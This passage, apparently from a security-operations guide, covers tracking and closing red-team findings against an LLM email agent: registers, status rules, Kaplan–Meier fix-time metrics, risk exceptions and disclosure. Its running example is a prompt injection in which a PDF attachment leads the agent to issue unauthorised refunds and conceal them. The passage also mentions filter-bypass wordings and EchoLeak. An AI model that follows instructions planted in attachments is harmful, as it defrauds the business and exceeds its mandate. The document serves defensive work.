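These cases are also a poor sample because of how they became public. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim held back the details of EchoLeak until Microsoft had fixed it. Researchers who follow that practice keep unfixed flaws out of the record, which makes vendors look faster than they are. Rehberger's project has the opposite effect, because Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says the project also aimed to expose vendors who didn't respond. Researchers also tend to pick well-known products. Aurascape's account comes from an announcement promoting its own work.

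Even an accurate patch date doesn't show how long the flaw existed before someone reported it, or whether anyone later tried to bypass the patch. The cases also involve large vendors that could update their own products centrally. A company like the shop, with a flaw in its own combination of prompt, tools and permissions, would rarely have a reason to publish its fix time.

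## Tracking findings until they are closed

The refund finding now has three deadlines, a set of fixes and a rule for closing it, and someone has to check that each step happens. Companies usually do this with a findings register, which lists each failure found in testing, its owner, its dates and the evidence for any fix. A company with a dozen findings can keep the register in a spreadsheet.

### What the register records

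| Field | Entry for the refund finding |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Customer email agent, with the model identifier, prompt hash and tool versions |
| Test cell | Attachment, unauthorised refund, concealment |
| Reproduction rate | 6 refunds in 200 attempts |
| Severity | High (7.8 under AIVSS 0.8), with all the inputs, including the $200 refund limit |
| Owner | One named engineering manager |
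| Deadlines | Contain by 4 November, mitigate by 16 November, remediate by 31 January |
| Dates met | Blank until a tester has checked |
| Fix | Each change to the agent, with its date |
| Retest evidence | The attacks, the attacking model, the number of attempts and the logs |

One person should own each finding, because when a whole team owns it, each member tends to leave it to someone else. AWS recommends keeping test scenarios, results and repair records in versioned storage, which makes it hard to change an old entry unnoticed. Few people should have access to the attack files, since they are working instructions for stealing from the shop.

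### From reported to closed, and sometimes back

A finding starts as reported and becomes confirmed once someone reproduces it. It then moves to contained, mitigated and closed as the organization passes each check. If nobody can reproduce the failure after enough attempts, the organization rejects the finding. New evidence can reopen a rejected or closed finding.

Anyone may report a finding or ask to reopen one. Only a tester may mark it as confirmed, contained, mitigated or reopened, and only the head of security may reject or close it. The engineer who built the fix may not change the finding's status, because they have the most reason to believe the fix works. In a company too small for separate roles, two engineers can check each other's fixes.

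The refund finding might go through the register like this:

| Date | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Reported | The tester files the PDF and the logs, and all three clocks start |
| 3 November | Confirmed | A second tester gets a refund on the 31st attempt, and a search of the payment records finds no theft |
| 4 November | Contained | Staff take over refund requests with attachments, and a tester checks this on the live agent |
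| 10 November | Contained | The new filter fails its retest when an automated search finds a wording that gets through |
| 13 November | Mitigated | The shop adds an approver behind the filter, and the two pass the retest together |
| 15 January | Closed | Automatic refunds now require a warehouse scan, the retest is clean and a reviewer has checked the code |
| 9 March | Reopened | A new "goodwill refund" option skips the scan, and the stored PDF works again |

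The March failure came from a release four days earlier. The shop had removed the filter and the approver in January, thinking it no longer needed them. Before the release, the regression suite ran the PDF 20 times without triggering a refund. If a flaw triggers a refund in 3% of runs, there is a 54% chance that 20 runs will produce none. The nightly attacks then found the flaw. The finding keeps its number and history but gets new deadlines, counted from 9 March. If the January fix had never worked, the shop should instead delete the January closing date and count the finding as open the whole time.

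### Why the average time to fix misleads

Most companies summarise their registers with the mean time to remediate (MTTR). Suppose the shop has ten findings. It closed six, on days 2, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20, and the other four are still open after 60 days. The mean of the six closing times is 10 days, which looks excellent against a 30-day deadline. But only 60% of the findings met that deadline, and the mean leaves out the four that missed it.

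Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can include the open findings. Statisticians call an open finding "censored", meaning that its closing time is unknown but must be longer than its present age. The Kaplan–Meier estimate gives the share of findings still open after t days:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every closing day up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of findings closed on day i, and nᵢ is the number still open and under observation just before. The second and third columns below apply this to the shop's ten findings. The last two columns show what changes if three of the four open findings are only four days old.

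| Day | Open before, if all four are 60 days old | Share still open | Open before, if three are 4 days old | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 80% | 6 | 75% |
| 8 | 8 | 70% | 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 7 | 60% | 4 | 45% |
| 15 | 6 | 50% | 3 | 30% |
| 20 | 5 | 40% | 2 | 15% |

The median is the day when the share of findings still open falls to 50% or less. It is day 15 in the first case and day 10 in the second. For the second, the calculation includes the three new findings for the four days the shop has observed them, then drops them. The simple mean is 10 days in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a shop has four neglected findings or three new ones.

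The median was 15 days, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten findings. Its 95% interval runs from 5 days to more than 60.

The method also assumes that findings which drop out would have closed at about the same rate as the rest. This is reasonable for new findings but not for ones a manager has given up on. The shop should keep counting those as open, or the curve will leave out the hardest findings.

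The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, worked through a larger example of 1,000 software vulnerabilities, of which 250 were still open. The 750 closed ones took a mean of 70 days to close and a median of 20. Counting the open ones as closed on the day someone last saw them raised the mean to 108 days, which is still too low. On the Kaplan–Meier curve, about 36% were still open after three months. Cyentia couldn't calculate a true mean because the vulnerability with the longest record was still open.

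Security reports often call the Kaplan–Meier median the "half-life" of findings. In Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*, Wade Baker of Cyentia uses penetration test results to compare the half-life of all findings with the median time companies took to fix the ones they fixed. The half-life was 3.2 years, while the median for fixed findings was 67 days. For serious findings, the half-life was 104 days and the median was 50 days.

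### How many LLM findings get fixed

The penetration tests in that comparison came from Cobalt, which gives Cyentia the data to analyse. Cobalt sells these tests, including tests of LLM applications. The latest edition, Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. In tests of AI and LLM applications, 32% of findings were high-risk, compared with 12% in all tests. Organisations had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test.

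According to the same report, the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings, but the 38% is for one type of test. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* gives a fairer comparison of 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low rate largely to faults inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. Prompt injection, the most frequent type of AI finding in Cobalt's data, fits that explanation. But companies have probably been testing LLM applications for less time than other software, so more of the LLM findings may be recent. A survival curve for each type of test would help separate the two explanations.

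Over the same year, the median time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt argues that this is good news because teams had moved from easy fixes to harder ones. That is plausible, since the share of findings fixed also rose, but the two medians don't show whether the fixes were harder. A manager who saw only the median would have missed the rise in the share fixed and concluded that the team was getting worse.

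HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, reports that the average time to resolve critical findings fell by 61% in two years, while the number of critical findings still open rose by 123%. The backlog grew because new reports arrived faster than teams resolved them.

These are mostly ordinary software flaws, and both companies profit from alarm about unfixed ones. Cobalt's AI category also mixes agents with chatbots that can't take actions. So the 38% is at best a rough guide to the share of agent findings that get fixed, and a company shouldn't treat it as a target.

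### Other measures worth reporting

No single figure describes a register well, but a few used together are hard to misread.

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to show beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Share closed on time, by deadline tier | One day late counts the same as one year late | The number of findings in each tier |
| Average age of overdue findings | It falls when new findings become overdue | The oldest finding and the number overdue |
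| Reopening rate | It is zero if nobody retests closed findings | The number of retests |
| Average age of coverage | It leaves out cells that nobody has tested | The oldest test and the number of untested cells |

The on-time share has to be calculated separately for each tier of the deadline table. If the shop closes 19 of 20 findings on time, its overall share is 95%, even if the late one is the only finding that could empty its bank account. The share should also leave out findings that aren't due yet. If three of the shop's ten findings are four days old and not yet due, and it closed six of the other seven on time, its share is six out of seven, or 86%.

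The average number of days overdue can fall even as more findings become overdue. If one finding is 200 days overdue and three more become overdue by a day, the average drops from 200 days to about 51.

The reopening rate is the share of closed findings that are reopened within a set period, such as six months. A low rate suggests that fixes hold, but only if the organization keeps attacking them. A new regression suite will probably raise the rate at first, and nobody should be blamed for that.

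Age of coverage is the time since the last valid test of each cell. It belongs with the register because a shop can easily avoid overdue findings by not testing. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* claims that the breadth of a company's monitoring predicts its risk better than its patching speed does. Tenable sells monitoring and draws its evidence from its own customers, but a long gap in testing would still make the shop's other figures hard to trust.

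### Accepting a risk for a limited time

Some findings will miss their deadlines for good reasons. Suppose the warehouse company can't supply its scan data until 28 February, four weeks after the remediation deadline. The shop then needs an exception, a written decision to accept the flaw until a set date.

The person who accepts the risk should be the one whose budget would bear the loss. Here that is the head of operations, who pays for wrongful refunds, and not the engineering manager who is about to miss the deadline. Serious findings should need a more senior person and allow less time. These limits are illustrative and follow the tiers of the deadline table:

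| Yes answers | Who may accept the risk | Longest exception |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four | Chief executive | 14 days |
| Two, or known use alone | Head of the department that bears the loss | 30 days |
| One | Head of the department that bears the loss | 90 days |
| None | Product owner | One year |

Every exception needs interim protection. For the refund finding, the approver stays in place, the refund limit drops to $20, and someone searches the payment records each week for refunds that followed an attachment.

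CISA's directive requires federal agencies to justify decisions to delay a fix. According to Tenable, the record should include the agency's answer to each of the four questions, why those answers allowed a delay, and why the agency considers the risk acceptable. If an answer changes, the agency has to reconsider. The shop can use the same rule. A single theft, or a colleague who restores the $200 limit, would end the exception immediately.

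If nobody has renewed the exception by 28 February, the agent should lose its refund tool the next morning, and someone then has to argue for turning it back on. Without a default like this, an expired exception becomes one more overdue entry in a list where everyone is used to seeing them. Renewal should need approval from someone more senior. The exception changes who is responsible for the flaw, but a thief can still use it, so the finding should count as open and late for as long as the exception lasts.

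The risk recorded for prompt injection as a class also needs an owner and a yearly review. It must not cover individual findings, or an engineer could close any of them by citing it.

### How people get around deadlines

A manager judged by the share of findings fixed on time can raise that share without fixing anything, for example by rating findings as less serious. Few people do this cynically, and more often an overworked engineer persuades himself that a finding was never that serious.

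The simplest way to avoid a mitigation deadline is to lower the finding's severity. If someone decides that strangers can't trigger the refund flaw, it has one yes answer instead of two, and the deadline moves from 14 days to 60. The shop should require a written reason for every change of rating and approval from outside the engineering team. It can also have another person rate ten findings a month without seeing the original ratings. Some downgrades are justified, for example after the shop cuts the refund limit, but the shop should question a downgrade made two days before a deadline.

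Another way to gain time is to delay the report or its confirmation. Starting the clocks on receipt removes most of the benefit, but a friendly tester may still hold a report back until the engineers have a quiet week. The head of security can check for this by comparing the report's date with the date the attack first worked, which is in the test logs. A second tester should also take a sample of rejected reports and retry each attack at least 100 times. The two-day limit on confirming and rating findings seems realistic, since security leaders in HackerOne's survey took an average of 30 hours to validate a critical finding.

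Engineers can also split a finding into pieces. They might record ten wordings of the refund instruction as ten findings, block nine with a filter, and report that they closed 90% on time, although the tenth wording still gets a refund. Rewordings share the original finding's deadline, so the register should list them under one parent finding that stays open until the last piece closes. Only parent findings should count in the statistics. In doubtful cases, the shop can use the one-rule test from Chen and colleagues' audit. Engineers can also abuse merging by folding an old finding into a newer one with a later deadline, so a merged finding should keep the earliest deadline.

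### Reports from outsiders

Customers and independent researchers will find flaws that the shop's testers missed, and they need a way to report them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle such reports. They found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays researchers for valid reports.

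The policies differed on what counts as a flaw. Prompt injection was eligible in 10 of 14 mentions, but jailbreaking in only 3 of 11. Some vendors also refused reports for reasons that would suit agents badly. Five vendors excluded failures that a researcher couldn't reproduce reliably, which would rule out the shop's refund finding, and two excluded flaws that the vendor couldn't patch. Under a better policy, researchers would report the number of attempts and successes, and vendors would accept a single success if the logs support it.

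In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws, which two of the co-authors, Ilona Cohen and Dane Sherrets, describe in a post for their employer (Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*). The proposal calls for standard flaw reports and a central hub that shares them among affected companies, because a flaw in one model often affects others. It also calls for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, because many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that finds flaws.

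*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a partly different team, turned the proposal into working software. The team compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, yet most identified the model only by name. Developers said they also need the version, the product used to access the model, and the location. FLARE-AI has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases.

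For a rented agent, that routing would save time because the shop, its vendor and the model's developer may all need the same report, but it wouldn't oblige any of them to act. An outsider can't see the shop's prompt hash or tool versions, so the shop's form should ask for the exact time of the attack so that a tester can look up both in the logs.

Outside reporters often set their own deadline, after which they publish their findings. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, gives vendors 120 days, and that Google Chrome's median fix time for outside reports was 44 days in 2025. Both figures are for ordinary software flaws, and few agent operators have Chrome's engineering resources. The shop should add the publication date to the register as a fourth deadline, and contact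 the researcher well before it if a fix is running late.

### What auditors and boards ask to see

Auditors usually pick a few findings and follow each through the register. The Cloud Security Alliance tells them to check that every finding has a repair plan with timestamps, a status, an owner and evidence of completion, and that someone verified the fix after deployment. They should also trace every finding in the latest penetration test report to closure or mitigation, in case the company copied only the easy ones into its register.

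An auditor can complete all of these checks without learning whether the fix works, because a screenshot of the old PDF failing once might pass as evidence of completion. The auditor would learn more by asking for the complete retest log, choosing one closed finding, and watching a tester run the stored attack a few hundred times, which costs about $10 in the shop's case.

A board needs much less detail. Tenable suggests giving it two numbers, the breadth of monitoring and the share of high-risk findings fixed on time. The shop's board should also see the oldest overdue finding and every exception in force, because directors may have to make decisions about them. A quarterly entry could read: "We have current tests for 60 of 120 cells. Of the six high-risk findings that came due, we closed five on time, and the sixth is 33 days late. Operations has accepted the refund flaw until 28 February,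 with a person approving each refund."

The figures should come straight from the register, because summaries tend to become more favourable as they pass up through management. In the survey for the Cyentia Institute report, 57% of top executives said that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* says that companies often set a deadline of seven days for high-risk findings, but the median organisation takes 39 days to fix them. This suggests that the executives are mistaken, so a board that wants to know about late findings should sometimes ask an engineer.
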